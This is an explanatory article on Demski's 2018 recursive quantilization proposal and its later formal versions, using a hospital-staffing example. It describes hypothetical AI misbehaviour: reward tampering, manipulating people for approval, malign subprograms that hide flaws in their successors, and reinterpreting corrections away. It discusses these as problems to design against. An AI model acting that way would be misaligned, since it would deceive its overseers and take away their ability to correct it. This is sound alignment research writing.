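# Recursive Quantilization: Abram Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value III" (2018)

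## What problem does the post address, and what is a quantilizer?

Recursive quantilization is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. It is meant for systems that search through many possible plans and rank them by a *value function*, a score that should track how good a plan is. Any such score is likely to be wrong for some plans, and a thorough search tends to find those plans. A *quantilizer*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor described in 2015, picks at random from the higher-ranked plans instead of taking the top one. Abram Demski proposed also using quantilizers to make the choices that a quantilizer depends on.

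Abram Demski published "Stable Pointers to Value III: Recursive Quantilization" on LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosts much informal alignment research, on 21 July 2018. The post takes about four minutes to read and drew four comments. Demski opens by warning that the idea is very loose and, before explaining it, calls it fairly hopeless, though interesting enough to follow.

### Wireheading, easy and hard

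The post was the third in a series about "pointers". A pointer is whatever part of an AI system specifies its goal, such as a reward signal, a formula or a model of somebody's wishes. A stable pointer keeps the system aimed at the intended thing even when the system is clever enough to find ways around it. Demski began the series in 2017 with "An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function". *Embedded Agency*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, lists that post among its references. *The Pointers Problem*, a later LessWrong post, uses the term "pointers" to name what its author considers the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

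Demski's second post, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), tidies up the argument of the first. It starts with an ordinary reinforcement learner, which predicts how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose that doing the assigned work earns 10 points, while rewiring the device that hands out points earns 1,000. If the learner can see both options, it will choose the rewiring. *Wireheading* means getting a high score by tampering with whatever produces it, and Demski calls this version the "easy" problem of wireheading.

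Designing the agent as an *observation-utility agent* removes this problem. Such an agent predicts what each plan would lead to and judges the result with its current value function, rather than predicting what score it will receive. The rewiring plan would leave the scoring device broken and no work done. The current value function rates that outcome poorly, whatever the broken device would show, so the agent has nothing to gain from tampering.

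Wireheading becomes a problem again when the agent's score depends on a person. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so designers are drawn to a value function that refers to somebody's preferences and leaves the machine to learn them. Demski includes in this group cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which the machine is uncertain about a person's goals and tries to infer them. But the designers still have to define "how much the person likes the plan", and most definitions let the agent score well by misleading the person or manipulating their psychology until they like what it does. The "hard" problem of wireheading is that the agent can tamper with the person in this way while leaving its value function intact.

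Demski next considered *approval-directed agents*, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Such an agent picks each action by how much a person would approve of it, and does not plan ahead to maximize approval. Demski saw two new difficulties. The agent needs a learned model of the person's judgment, and someone needs grounds for trusting that model. The agent also has to compete with systems that do plan ahead, without the obvious advantage that planning gives them.

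Steven Byrnes returned to this framing in March 2026 in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is iterated amplification, Christiano's training scheme, which Byrnes does not expect to work). Byrnes presents the two repairs as the same approach. The observation-utility agent uses its current value function to score a plan to edit that function, and the approval-directed agent uses the person's current judgment to score a plan to brainwash that person. Both plans get low scores.

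Byrnes also explains Demski's two difficulties in more detail. A working system would need billions or trillions of judgments, on plans expressed in terms of a world-model that no one can read, so a learned stand-in has to do the consulting instead of a real person. The stand-in will at some point judge differently from the person it imitates. It is also limited to what that person knows. If the machine is designing futuristic nanotechnology, an imitation of today's supervisor may not understand the question. Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the arrangement can work at all. Someone who admires an honest friend will often refuse to trick that friend into thinking them honest, because they imagine the friend disapproving of the trick. One commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, there is no feedback to correct it. Byrnes does not claim to have a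 plan, and leaves open whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

### Three attempts to teach a machine to build bridges

Demski's second post works through an analogy, which Demski admits is messy, in which the goal is a state of the physical world. Someone wants a machine to build bridges and has examples to show it.

The obvious method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts camera footage into "successful bridge-building" and everything else, and use its output to direct the machine. The machine can then get the "successful" label by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The trainers can add footage of a television in front of the camera and label it as failure, but they cannot foresee every trick, and the machine may keep learning while the classifier stays fixed.

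The trainers therefore have the machine first build a model of the physical world, aimed only at accurate prediction, and they apply the classifier to the state of that model instead of the camera image. A new trick with a screen now fails because the plan contains no bridge. The method still works when the machine's model of physics changes, because the trainers refit the classifier to the original examples.

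But people labelled the examples, so the machine could instead interpret "building a bridge" as "being one of the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system". This interpretation fits the training data at least as well as the intended one, and better wherever a labeller made a mistake. More negative examples wouldn't help, because an example that distinguished the two interpretations would have to be labelled both positive and negative.

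In the last attempt, people instead judge the machine's hypotheses about the goal, and the machine learns to predict their judgments. Demski was unsure how this should work in detail. In one version, people classify invented cases, such as a bridge being built in a world where no one is around to label anything. This counts as bridge-building under the intended interpretation of the goal but not under the rival one. For this to work, the machine must explain its learned concepts in terms people can follow, which is itself a large unsolved problem.

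Each change to the feedback removes the need for a whole family of patches, but the designers then end up writing new patches one level up. The third post starts from this pattern.

### Choosing less greedily

These repairs change where the score comes from, whereas Taylor's quantilizer keeps the same score but changes how hard the system searches for high-scoring options.

The reason for holding back is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what we want stops tracking it when we optimize hard for the measure. In *Another view of quantilizers* (January 2016), Taylor explains this in terms of extremes. Over the normal range, a paperclip factory that makes more paperclips is more useful to its owner, but one that makes an astronomical number is probably doing something the owner would hate.

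Taylor set out the alternative in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". A quantilizer needs a value function, a fraction q, and a *safe distribution* (Taylor calls it the "base distribution"), which is a source of random options in which disasters are rare. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, suggests using actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the options by the value function, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. When q is 100%, it copies the safe distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer, which always takes the top-ranked option.

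The safety guarantee takes a few lines. Write P(x) for the chance that the safe distribution produces option x, and Q(x) for the chance that the quantilizer does. The options that survive the cut have a total probability of q, so to make their chances add up to 1 again the procedure divides each by q:

Q(x) = P(x)/q if x is in the top fraction, and Q(x) = 0 if it is not.

So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the safe distribution. The bound also holds for an option that straddles the cut-off, since it keeps only part of its probability. If the disastrous options have a total probability of c under the safe distribution, called the *catastrophe probability*, then their total probability under the quantilizer is at most c/q.

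Suppose a hospital has 10,000 possible staffing plans, all equally likely under the safe distribution, and one of them is disastrous, so c = 0.0001. The value function rewards low wage costs, and the disastrous plan ranks first because it saves money by leaving intensive care unstaffed at night. A maximizer is certain to pick it. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the disastrous one. If that plan ranked 5,000th instead, the quantilizer would never pick it.

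| Fraction kept (q) | Plans kept | Highest possible risk of disaster (c/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 (a maximizer) | 100% |

Nobody had to know which plan was disastrous or why. This is the method's main attraction, because the faults in a value function that worry people most are the ones they have not thought of.

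The same arithmetic covers harms of different sizes. If every option has some hidden harm, the average harm from a quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times the average under the safe distribution, which is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. This bound is guaranteed only if harm can't be negative. If some options carried large hidden benefits, these could offset the harms in the original average, and the cut might remove the benefits and keep the harms.

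Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any rule that offers this protection against an unknown harm. Such a rule must never make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, because that option might be the harmful one. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score within that limit by giving the top-ranked option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

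In the January 2016 post, Taylor derives the same rule from Goodhart's law. Taylor assumes that the value function is accurate on average over the safe distribution. If the average error is one point across 10,000 staffing plans, a single plan could be wrong by 10,000 points and all the others exactly right. A maximizer may choose that plan, while a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has an expected error of at most 100 points. Taylor then treats the errors as if an adversary had placed them and asks which way of choosing does best in the worst case. The answer is a quantilizer for some value of q, combined with a rule to do nothing unless the worst case is still positive.

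*Satisficing*, an older and similar idea, means accepting any option that is good enough. Its known weakness is that a satisficing machine might build a maximizer and hand over the job, because that is a very effective way to get a good-enough result. According to MIRI's announcement, a quantilizer can avoid this problem. If handing the decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the safe distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well that action scores.

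The protection reduces performance. The hospital gets a random plan from the best hundred, which is usually not the best harmless one. Halving q makes the selection stricter but doubles the permitted risk. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considered quantilizers that draw their options from a generative model, an AI system that produces samples resembling its training data. He concluded that the gain in capability was small relative to the safety lost. A bigger model trained for longer would probably do better. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

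The number c matters most for Demski's post. The bound is only as good as the safe distribution, which the quantilizer does not check. If the hospital's planners believe that one plan in 10,000 is disastrous when the true figure is one in 100, then at q = 1% the bound rises to 100% and is useless. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that the method depends heavily on how its designers specify the distribution, and that it behaves badly in repeated games, where the total risk depends on more than one draw. A hospital has years of old rotas to use, but for a task that no one has done before there may be no record of ordinary behaviour, and a person who could fully describe a safe set of options would already have solved much of the problem. In the 2018 post, Demski considers the case where a suitable distribution probably exists but nobody knows which one it is, and proposes that the machine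 should learn it.

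## How does the 2018 proposal work, and can people give it the feedback it needs?

The 2018 post grew out of a conversation Demski had that day with the AI researcher Lawrence Chan, who described a strategy of "going meta" that he mostly distrusted. Chan's example was learning human values. A machine can watch what people do and try to infer what they want, but the same behaviour fits many sets of values. A ward manager who puts only two nurses on every Sunday night might care mainly about the wage bill, or might care about patients and underestimate how many arrive on Sundays. Even ten more years of rotas wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they would fit both.

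Going meta means adding a different kind of data. People look at examples of other people trying to do things and label each one with the values it expresses. The machine uses these labels to learn how to infer values from behaviour. If it learns a bad method, the designers can go meta again and teach it how to learn such methods, and so on. Each repetition adds a new *meta-level*.

Demski saw this as an extension of what machine learning has done in other fields, where learning algorithms have taken over some of researchers' work of writing down hypotheses and testing them. In alignment, handing the problem to a learning algorithm often looks like a bad idea, because nobody can write down the score it should aim for. The designers could instead have the machine learn how people would go about solving the problem. Demski wanted each level of learning to give people a new place to say what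 they want, including which ways of solving the original problem are acceptable. They could tell the machine, for instance, that it must not win approval for a staffing plan by writing a misleading summary of it. Other researchers' "learning to learn" methods have a different aim, which is to help a system pick up new tasks faster.

Demski then asked for the *fixed point* of this move, which takes some part of the system that the designers had set by hand and has the machine learn it from people. A fixed point of an operation is something that the operation leaves unchanged. For example, if you keep pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles at about 0.739 and further presses don't change it. At the fixed point of Demski's move, human feedback would already govern every search the system makes, so repeating the move would add nothing. The only exceptions would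 be extremely simple operations that people trust as they are.

Stopping after a few steps leaves the original problem in place, because each step back needs its own search. To learn how to read values from behaviour, the machine tries many candidate methods and keeps one that agrees with the labels. Agreement with the labels is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it. A hard search may find a method that has merely learned which answers the labellers like. It may also find what Demski calls an optimization daemon, a program that pursues a goal other than the one the designers intended. Avoiding search is hardly an option, because Demski knew of almost no other way to produce intelligent behaviour.

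### Learning where the score can be trusted

Recursive quantilization was Demski's attempt to make this more concrete, though it did not capture everything Demski wanted from the fixed point. The scheme starts with a supplied value function, and the machine has to learn a safe distribution on which that function can be trusted.

The machine learns which distribution is safe by searching for hypotheses that fit people's feedback. To limit the damage from Goodhart's law, it quantilizes this search too. But the new quantilizer needs its own safe distribution, one that produces hypotheses about safe distributions. Nobody knows that distribution either, so the machine has to search for it, which raises the same problem.

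Suppose the hospital from the earlier example is new and has no rotas of its own. Its managers supply a value function that rewards low wage costs. The machine needs a source of plans whose cheap plans are also sound. One candidate source takes rotas from a similar hospital and swaps a few shifts. Nearly all of its plans staff intensive care at night, and the cheaper ones save money by trimming the overlap between shifts. Another assigns nurses to shifts at random, and many of its cheapest plans leave a ward without nurses.

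Say the machine has 200 candidate sources, all equally likely, and people have marked a few dozen rotas as acceptable or dangerous. It ranks the sources by how well their output matches these judgments. The top source may be excellent, or it may mostly copy the rotas people marked acceptable and leave intensive care empty in the rest. With q = 10%, the machine picks one of the best 20 sources at random. If one of the 200 is disastrous, the chance of picking it is at most 5%. But this bound depends on the list, and it would be useless if half of the sources were disastrous. The next level's task is to draw up a better list.

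| Level | What the machine has to find | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | Plans that the value function rates highly | A cheap rota for next month |
| Meta-level 1 | A distribution containing only plans that the value function judges correctly | A source of rotas in which the cheap ones are also sound |
| Meta-level 2 | A distribution containing only distributions over plans that the learning algorithm at level 1 judges correctly | A way of generating sources of rotas, none of which would fool the check on sources |

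The word "only" in Demski's definitions is stricter than necessary, because a quantilizer can tolerate some errors if they are small on average.

The scheme uses quantilizers to choose a plan and, at every higher level, to choose a safe distribution. The value function for plans stays as the managers supplied it. The machine could therefore learn to stay among rotas where saving on wages does little harm, but it could not learn that the managers should have rewarded short waiting times instead. Demski wanted people to be able to refine the value function too, and the idea of what it means to learn that function, but the 2018 post gives no formal procedure for either. It also does not specify how to turn people's feedback into a score for a candidate distribution.

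### Starting with questions

A machine can't finish an endless series of searches before it chooses its first plan. Demski proposes starting it with very broad beliefs about which distributions might be safe. A machine this uncertain has little reason to rely on the value function anywhere, so it barely optimizes. In the hospital example, it would keep q close to 100%. Meanwhile, it asks people questions, following a strategy that its programmers wrote by hand.

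As the answers narrow its beliefs, the machine can be more selective. It also starts to favour questions that would settle the most important ambiguities, a technique called active learning. For example, asking whether one nurse may cover two wards at night is more useful than asking whether the day shift may start ten minutes later. But choosing questions is also a form of optimization, and a machine that optimized too strongly might choose questions whose answers it could influence. Demski limits optimization in the choice of questions to the level the machine allows in its other choices.

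People couldn't answer separate questions about every level, so the levels have to share what the machine learns. Demski proposes that it learn a single safe distribution for all of them, representing something like the human idea of a "non-fishy" way of doing things. A rota that looks fully staffed because it lists nurses who have left is fishy. So is a source of rotas that produces good ones for the weeks inspectors usually check and bad ones for the rest. Both look good only where someone is likely to check. A machine that learned to avoid this in rotas might also avoid it in sources of rotas, without anybody having to explain it again.

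The 2018 post does not settle how one distribution could serve all the levels, given that a rota and a source of rotas are different kinds of object. Demski wrote in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a post from late 2020, that the idea had no formal model until "Learning Normativity", posted shortly before.

### Can people judge a distribution?

The problem that most struck Demski was that people would have great trouble giving feedback at even slightly high meta-levels. A manager can read a rota and see that a ward has no staff. But to judge a source of rotas, the manager has to know what it produces in general, which requires looking at typical and less typical examples and having some reason to believe they are representative. Demski adds that someone should read the code that produces the examples, to check that it isn't intelligently pursuing a goal of its own.

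Checking a source takes a long time, even if nothing in it is hidden. If one rota in 10,000 is disastrous, an inspector has to read about 30,000 randomly drawn rotas to have a 95% chance of seeing a disastrous one. At a minute each, this takes 500 hours. One level up, the inspector has to judge a way of generating sources, and could do so by checking 200 of the sources it generates. Checking them this way would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. These estimates assume that the inspector recognizes a disastrous rota on sight.

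Inspecting the program directly could be much quicker than sampling its output, if people had the tools to understand it. Demski thought that useful feedback at the higher levels would require a massive advance in such transparency tools, or in methods that let an overseer follow how a system reaches its decisions.

The four comments under the post are mostly about this problem. One commenter expected the series of levels to end in epistemic circularity. The designers would eventually need to know something about a distribution that they couldn't learn by adding another level, because learning it would amount to putting all inductive reasoning on a secure foundation. The commenter compared this to the problem of the criterion, which philosophers commonly trace to the ancient Greek thinker Pyrrho. To tell whether a belief is true, a person needs a test, and to tell whether that test is good,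 they need another. According to *The Problem of the Criterion*, a LessWrong reference entry, more knowledge can't provide the foundation for knowledge, and people commonly fall back on self-consistency, ungrounded assumptions or practical purpose.

The commenter still saw some use in going meta, since it could reduce the number of assumptions designers have to make. That is compatible with Demski's plan, which also starts from assumptions, because it relies on simple operations that people trust and on a hand-written habit of asking questions. But the objection does mean that adding more levels can't remove the need to trust something.

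Another commenter doubted that good feedback on the meta-levels exists. People can advise on method in a particular case, but the advice may not apply elsewhere. A manager might reasonably say "don't trust rotas that rely on agency staff" about one hospital, but that advice could be wrong for a remote hospital that has always depended on agency staff. The same commenter suggested that higher levels might still be easier to learn, because they involve fewer concepts. If people could give better feedback, or if machines could learn from unreliable feedback, lessons from the higher levels would probably generalize better.

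The next reply shared both intuitions but questioned whether the higher levels really have fewer concepts. Naively, there are exponentially more distributions over distributions than there are distributions. Suppose, for simplicity, that a distribution just gives equal chances to some selection of plans. Ten plans then allow 1,023 distributions, and the number of distributions over those, counted the same way, has 308 digits. The commenter acknowledged that a strong preference for simple hypotheses would cut this down a lot, but suspected that higher levels seem small mainly because people are bad at telling similar ideas apart there. It is often easier to work out what an action will lead to than what adopting an ethical system will lead to, and philosophers seem more confused about metaethics than about ethics.

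The commenter who had proposed the smaller space agreed, and revised the claim to say that if good meta-level feedback exists, the space of concepts should be smaller at the meta-level than at the object level. This makes the claim more plausible but less useful to Demski, since it is unclear whether such feedback exists.

### What if people fail at level six?

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, raised a similar objection in January 2021 when he reviewed the version of the scheme in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. That version relies on *process-level feedback*, which concerns how a system reached an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Shah thought the scheme depended heavily on people giving such feedback well at arbitrarily high levels. People thinking in the abstract often miss considerations that would be obvious to them in a concrete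 case. He added that the size of the problem was hard to judge without more concrete examples.

Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, and that people would have to provide a lot of information about many levels. But while the system had to be able to use feedback at any level, it did not need to receive feedback at every level, because it should generalize from the levels where people had given some. For example, it might learn a way to recognize manipulation that applies at every level.

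Shah asked what use there was in handling feedback that people never give. He also asked whether Demski would be happy with the same scheme limited to five levels if people couldn't give feedback above level five.

Demski replied that it depends on why people fail, and that some possible reasons would significantly change the case for the scheme. One reason Demski considered is that people can't keep six levels in mind at once. In that case, the obvious way to extrapolate from their feedback would copy their confusion at level six. Demski proposed teaching the system to reason instead as if it had received the feedback people would have given with better working memory, to the extent that people regard such improved versions of themselves as better reasoners.

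The system can also learn about a level from what people do one level below. If people habitually reason in a certain way, they probably approve of reasoning that way. This inference sometimes fails, because people have some habits of thought they would reject, and the system would have to learn caution from such cases. Some lessons, such as advice on how to handle probabilities or a warning to look out for programs with goals of their own, apply directly at every level.

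This is a reasonable answer if people have views about the higher levels but lack the memory to express them. It is weaker if they have no views about those levels, because the system would have nothing to extrapolate from. It also moves much of the work from people to the machine, which has to generalize in a way people would approve of. The 2018 commenter had doubted this kind of generalization, questioning whether advice on method carries over from one case to another.

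Shah accepted that many ideas apply to all levels, but did not see how feedback on one level would affect the others in the scheme as described. Demski conceded that the post had not explained this. Demski's main argument was that a compact system that must answer questions about any level can't store separate answers for each, so it has to generalize. This is a good reason to expect some kind of generalization, but it doesn't show that the system would learn the intended lesson.

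Shah also worried about the order of feedback. If early feedback determines how the system interprets later feedback, a few early mistakes could teach it to ignore people. Demski's ideal solution was to restart training after each new piece of feedback, so that all the feedback counts from the beginning. This would take far too much computation, so a real system could only approximate it. Shah still did not understand how this would remove the problem, but didn't think the misunderstanding was worth pursuing.

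Shah also doubted that a system has to learn at every level. He thought a fixed way of interpreting feedback might be good enough, particularly if it treats the feedback as uncertain. Many researchers use a model called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people may choose any option but are more likely to choose better ones. Demski agreed that this works fairly well for current systems, but said that a much more powerful system relying on it would reach badly wrong conclusions, because the model implies that the most common choice is the best one. If most people make the same mistake, the system would treat that mistake as what they want.

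Shah's answer was to update the model as systems become more capable. Shah did not expect anyone to find a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems, and preferred an approach that lets people notice when a method stops working and fix it. Demski thought designers would eventually want to automate this process of stepping back and revising the method. They would first write safe behaviour by hand, then get tired of that and write a score for the machine to optimize. Later they would have the machine learn the score, and later still learn how to learn it. The two also disagreed about how much time there would be for repairs. Demski considered even a system slightly smarter than any human dangerous if its values were somewhat wrong, whereas Shah expected that a fixed way of interpreting feedback could still work for systems well beyond human ability.

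### Complete feedback

In 2024 Demski used a different model to revisit the question of what people must be able to correct. In *logical induction*, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, imaginary traders bet on statements, and the market prices serve as the system's beliefs. Traders who bet well gain money and influence. Demski calls feedback *complete* if the person training the system can add any trader to the market. The trainer can then counter any part of the system's reasoning by adding a trader who makes the opposite bets.

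If a trainer can only give rewards, the system may come to believe that whatever earns a reward is good, including deceiving the trainer. The trainer can't correct this belief with rewards, because it fits any pattern of them. With complete feedback, the trainer can reject the belief directly. Demski argues that any system with incomplete feedback will have some harmful hypotheses that training can't rule out.

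The 2024 idea keeps the aim of leaving every part of the system open to human feedback, but doesn't use quantilizers or a stack of safe distributions. It mostly clarifies the answer to Shah by stating more clearly what the ability to receive feedback is for. Demski presents complete feedback as necessary for safety but says it is not sufficient. The trainer still has to recognize manipulative hypotheses and teach the system which feedback is legitimate, meaning feedback the system did not get by manipulating someone. Demski left open whether a system could learn this distinction without also gaining a reason to ignore honest corrections that it mistakes for corrupt ones.

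## How was the idea made precise, and how does it differ from iterated amplification?

The first formal version of recursive quantilization appeared in November 2020, near the end of Demski's *Learning Normativity*. Most of that post is about the broader problem of how a machine could learn correct behaviour when nobody can supply a perfectly reliable standard for it. Demski's main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes and from grammar rules that have exceptions, and linguists still can't write down the complete rules. Yet nearly everyone learns the language, and some pupils write better than their teachers.

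Demski lists nine requirements for a machine that learns in this way. It should cope with errors in any piece of feedback, accept feedback that people are unsure about, and revise its view of what the feedback meant when needed. It shouldn't need a perfect value function at any level, and it should learn at every level and share what it learns between them. People should be able to comment on how the machine arrived at an answer. Their comments should reach every part of the machine that adapts, and the machine should generalize from them.

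Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't generalize from such comments. Suppose a machine considers four hypotheses equally likely, and two of them share a suspicious piece of code. If a person rules out one of the two, the machine rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, which raises the other suspicious hypothesis from 25% to 33%. The person would have to find and remove every bad hypothesis separately.

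### One kind of object for every level

To let one safe distribution serve all the levels, Demski had every level choose the same kind of object, a *unified type for all arguments*, or UTAA. Each UTAA bundles four things:

- an answer, such as a rota for next month
- a value function for ranking UTAAs
- a safe distribution that produces UTAAs
- a setting for q

In practice a UTAA would be a program or neural network that can produce these things, because a full table of scores or probabilities would be too big to store.

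A quantilizer now takes its value function from one UTAA, its safe distribution from another and q from a third. It makes its random choice as before and produces a new UTAA, which can serve as an input to another quantilizer. A manager who only wants a rota takes the answer from the last UTAA and ignores the rest.

Linking quantilizers in this way produces a tree. The last quantilizer needs three UTAAs, the three quantilizers that supply them need nine, and a tree ten levels deep starts from 59,049. Demski wants a tree so deep that adding another level makes no difference. At that point the UTAAs it produces follow a *stationary distribution*, which one more round of quantilizing leaves unchanged:

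If A, B and C are independent draws from D, then quantilize(A, B, C) also has the distribution D.

This is a version of the fixed point Demski asked for in 2018. Anyone with a suitable stationary distribution could draw one UTAA from it and use its answer without running the tree.

### Why the starting distribution matters

A stationary distribution can still be terrible. For example, a UTAA might give a rota with no nurses as its answer and have a safe distribution that produces only copies of that UTAA. If every UTAA in the tree is one of these copies, each quantilizer returns another copy, so the distribution is stationary. Demski expected there to be many useless or harmful fixed points.

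The designers therefore need a way to steer towards a good stationary distribution. Demski uses the *starting distribution*, which supplies the UTAAs at the bottom of the tree. The designers can reach any stationary distribution this way, since a tree that starts from one stays there. Some starting distributions might never lead to a stationary one, and Demski would handle those with a formal device, such as a limit on program size.

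The effect of the starting distribution is hard to predict from the effects of its parts. In a Markov chain, where each state depends only on the one before, an even mix of two starting states leads to an even mix of their results. This isn't true of the tree, because each quantilizer combines several independent draws. Demski compares the tree to flipping a coin marked 1 and 0 twice and feeding the results into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. If the coin lands on 1 with probability p, the gate outputs 1 with probability 2p(1 − p). A coin that always lands on the same side therefore gives 0, but a fair coin, which is an even mix of the always-0 and always-1 coins, gives 1 half the time.

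In the same way, two groups of UTAAs might each lead to sound rotas but lead to dangerous ones when mixed, because a value function from one group may rank options from the other group's safe distribution. The machine therefore has to compare whole starting distributions rather than judge each starting UTAA separately.

### Turning feedback into judgments on UTAAs

The machine learns by turning feedback about any level into evidence for or against certain UTAAs. It then adjusts the probability of the starting distributions that tend to produce those UTAAs.

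| What people provide | What the machine checks in each UTAA |
|---|---|
| A label saying that a rota is dangerous | Whether its answer is that rota |
| Evidence about what makes a rota good | Whether its value function agrees |
| Records of ordinary human behaviour | How well its safe distribution fits them |
| Advice on judging safe distributions | How its value function rates other UTAAs' safe distributions |
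| Advice on judging value functions | How its value function rates other UTAAs' value functions |
| Examples of suspicious code | Whether its value function gives low scores to UTAAs with such code |

Unlike the 2018 procedure, this one can also learn the value function for plans, so the hospital's managers could teach the machine that short waiting times matter. They could also teach it to tell a good value function from a bad one. The drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, because without a better algorithm the machine has to build a large tree and run it many times to find out where a single starting distribution leads.

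### Two failures

Demski thought the most serious problem was that the machine can't reinterpret feedback. The designers set a fixed rule for turning each kind of feedback into a judgment on UTAAs. Suppose a manager calls a rota "weird" and the rule treats this as "dangerous". Even if the machine later learns that the manager only meant "unusual", it will go on counting the remark against every UTAA with that rota.

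The other failure involves malign UTAAs, which pursue harmful aims of their own. If most of the starting UTAAs are malign, they could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle flaws, and every later generation could inherit these flaws. By the time the tree settled, the stationary distribution would no longer contain the malign UTAAs, so marking them down would have no effect.

People could instead mark down malign UTAAs in the starting distribution. But no earlier quantilizer selected those UTAAs, so the machine can't learn from this feedback which kinds of selection let malign programs through. The only solution Demski saw was to limit the starting distributions to those that are already stationary. A malign UTAA at the start would then be equally common at every later step, and evidence against it would also count against the UTAAs that select it. But nobody knows how to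 work with stationary distributions directly, without first running the tree and any malign code in it.

A commenter suggested a different way to interpret feedback, starting from a *communication prior*, the assumption that somebody is trying to tell the machine something. In the commenter's example, from the word game Codenames, the clue "blue" could refer to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather", so "sky" and "sapphire" is the better guess. A machine could likewise interpret feedback by inferring why a person chose one message over the alternatives.

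Demski agreed that a machine needs to treat feedback as communication and acknowledged that the UTAA model leaves this out. But Demski thought that starting there was wrong, because it would hard-code one model of how people communicate, which the machine could never get beyond. Demski preferred to work out how a machine could learn at every level and then teach it about communication. The commenter had suggested that the machine could notice mistakes in its own source code by treating the code as another message from its designers, but Demski thought this would be very difficult. The commenter largely accepted the criticism and added that essentially no theory existed of how a machine would move beyond its first model of communication.

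### What is iterated amplification?

In 2018 Demski compared recursive quantilization to Christiano's work in a single sentence, saying only that it was similar to some of the intuitions behind HCH and iterated amplification. The second formal version is much closer to Christiano's approach and borrows its training structure.

HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". A hospital manager, for example, could put questions to a machine that answers exactly as the manager would with access to such a machine. The imagined manager inside the machine can therefore ask for help too, and so on, which produces a tree of managers who each handle a small part of the problem. Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgment. Like stationary distributions, HCH may have several consistent solutions, because the tree is endless. If every manager repeats the machine's answer,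 for example, any answer is consistent. In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, Demski suggested avoiding this by giving each question a limited budget for further questions.

Nobody can run a huge tree of people, so iterated amplification trains a model to approximate one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure. In the *amplification* step, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, gets the model's answers to those and combines them into a final answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, which is called *distillation*. At first the model answers at random, so the person effectively works alone. Once the model has learned to copy the person's easiest answers, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers in turn.

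The method assumes that a person working with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement gives the model something to learn. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person could ask about costs, usefulness and risks, and then decide how much each should count. There is no outside measure of which design is better, so the model has to learn the person's values from how the person combines the answers.

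The paper tests the method on five toy problems. In one, the model has to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find the item's position after 20 repetitions, the model can be asked for its position after ten, and then where an item in that position would be after ten more. Models trained with this method learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break a question down, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

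The experiments show that the training loop can be stable and efficient, but they used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, so they didn't test whether people can break down real problems. Christiano and colleagues left that question to later work. As of March 2026, Byrnes still did not expect the approach to work.

### The second version

In December 2020, *Recursive Quantilizers II* replaced the UTAA with a *question-answering system* (QAS). A person can ask a QAS for a rota, for a value function that judges other QASs, or for a safe distribution over them. Demski left open how to set q, which could stay fixed or come from another QAS.

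The comparison with iterated amplification here is to the version in which the model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this *imitative amplification*. Demski keeps the alternation between amplification and distillation but uses a quantilizer for the amplification step:

1. People supply a first value function and a first safe distribution over QASs.
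2. A quantilizer uses them to select QASs.
3. A faster model learns to generate QASs like the selected ones.
4. The procedure draws two QASs from this model and asks one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution.
5. A quantilizer uses these to select new QASs, and another fast model learns to imitate the result.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat until another round makes no difference. Because the procedure draws the QASs independently, no QAS has to judge itself, and one may catch mistakes that another missed.

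The first value function scores QASs against a large collection of human feedback. Much of this feedback is questions with human-written answers, which give the QASs general knowledge of the world. People also examine the code of many QASs and label each one "ok" or "bad", and they mark bad steps in records of QASs at work. The QASs learn to imitate these inspections when they judge each other.

### Listening and reinterpreting

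Demski wanted people to always be able to correct the machine, a requirement called *robust listening*. He also wanted the machine to be free to reach a completely different view of what people meant, which Demski calls *arbitrary reinterpretation*. These aims conflict, because a machine that can reinterpret anything can reinterpret a correction so that it has no effect.

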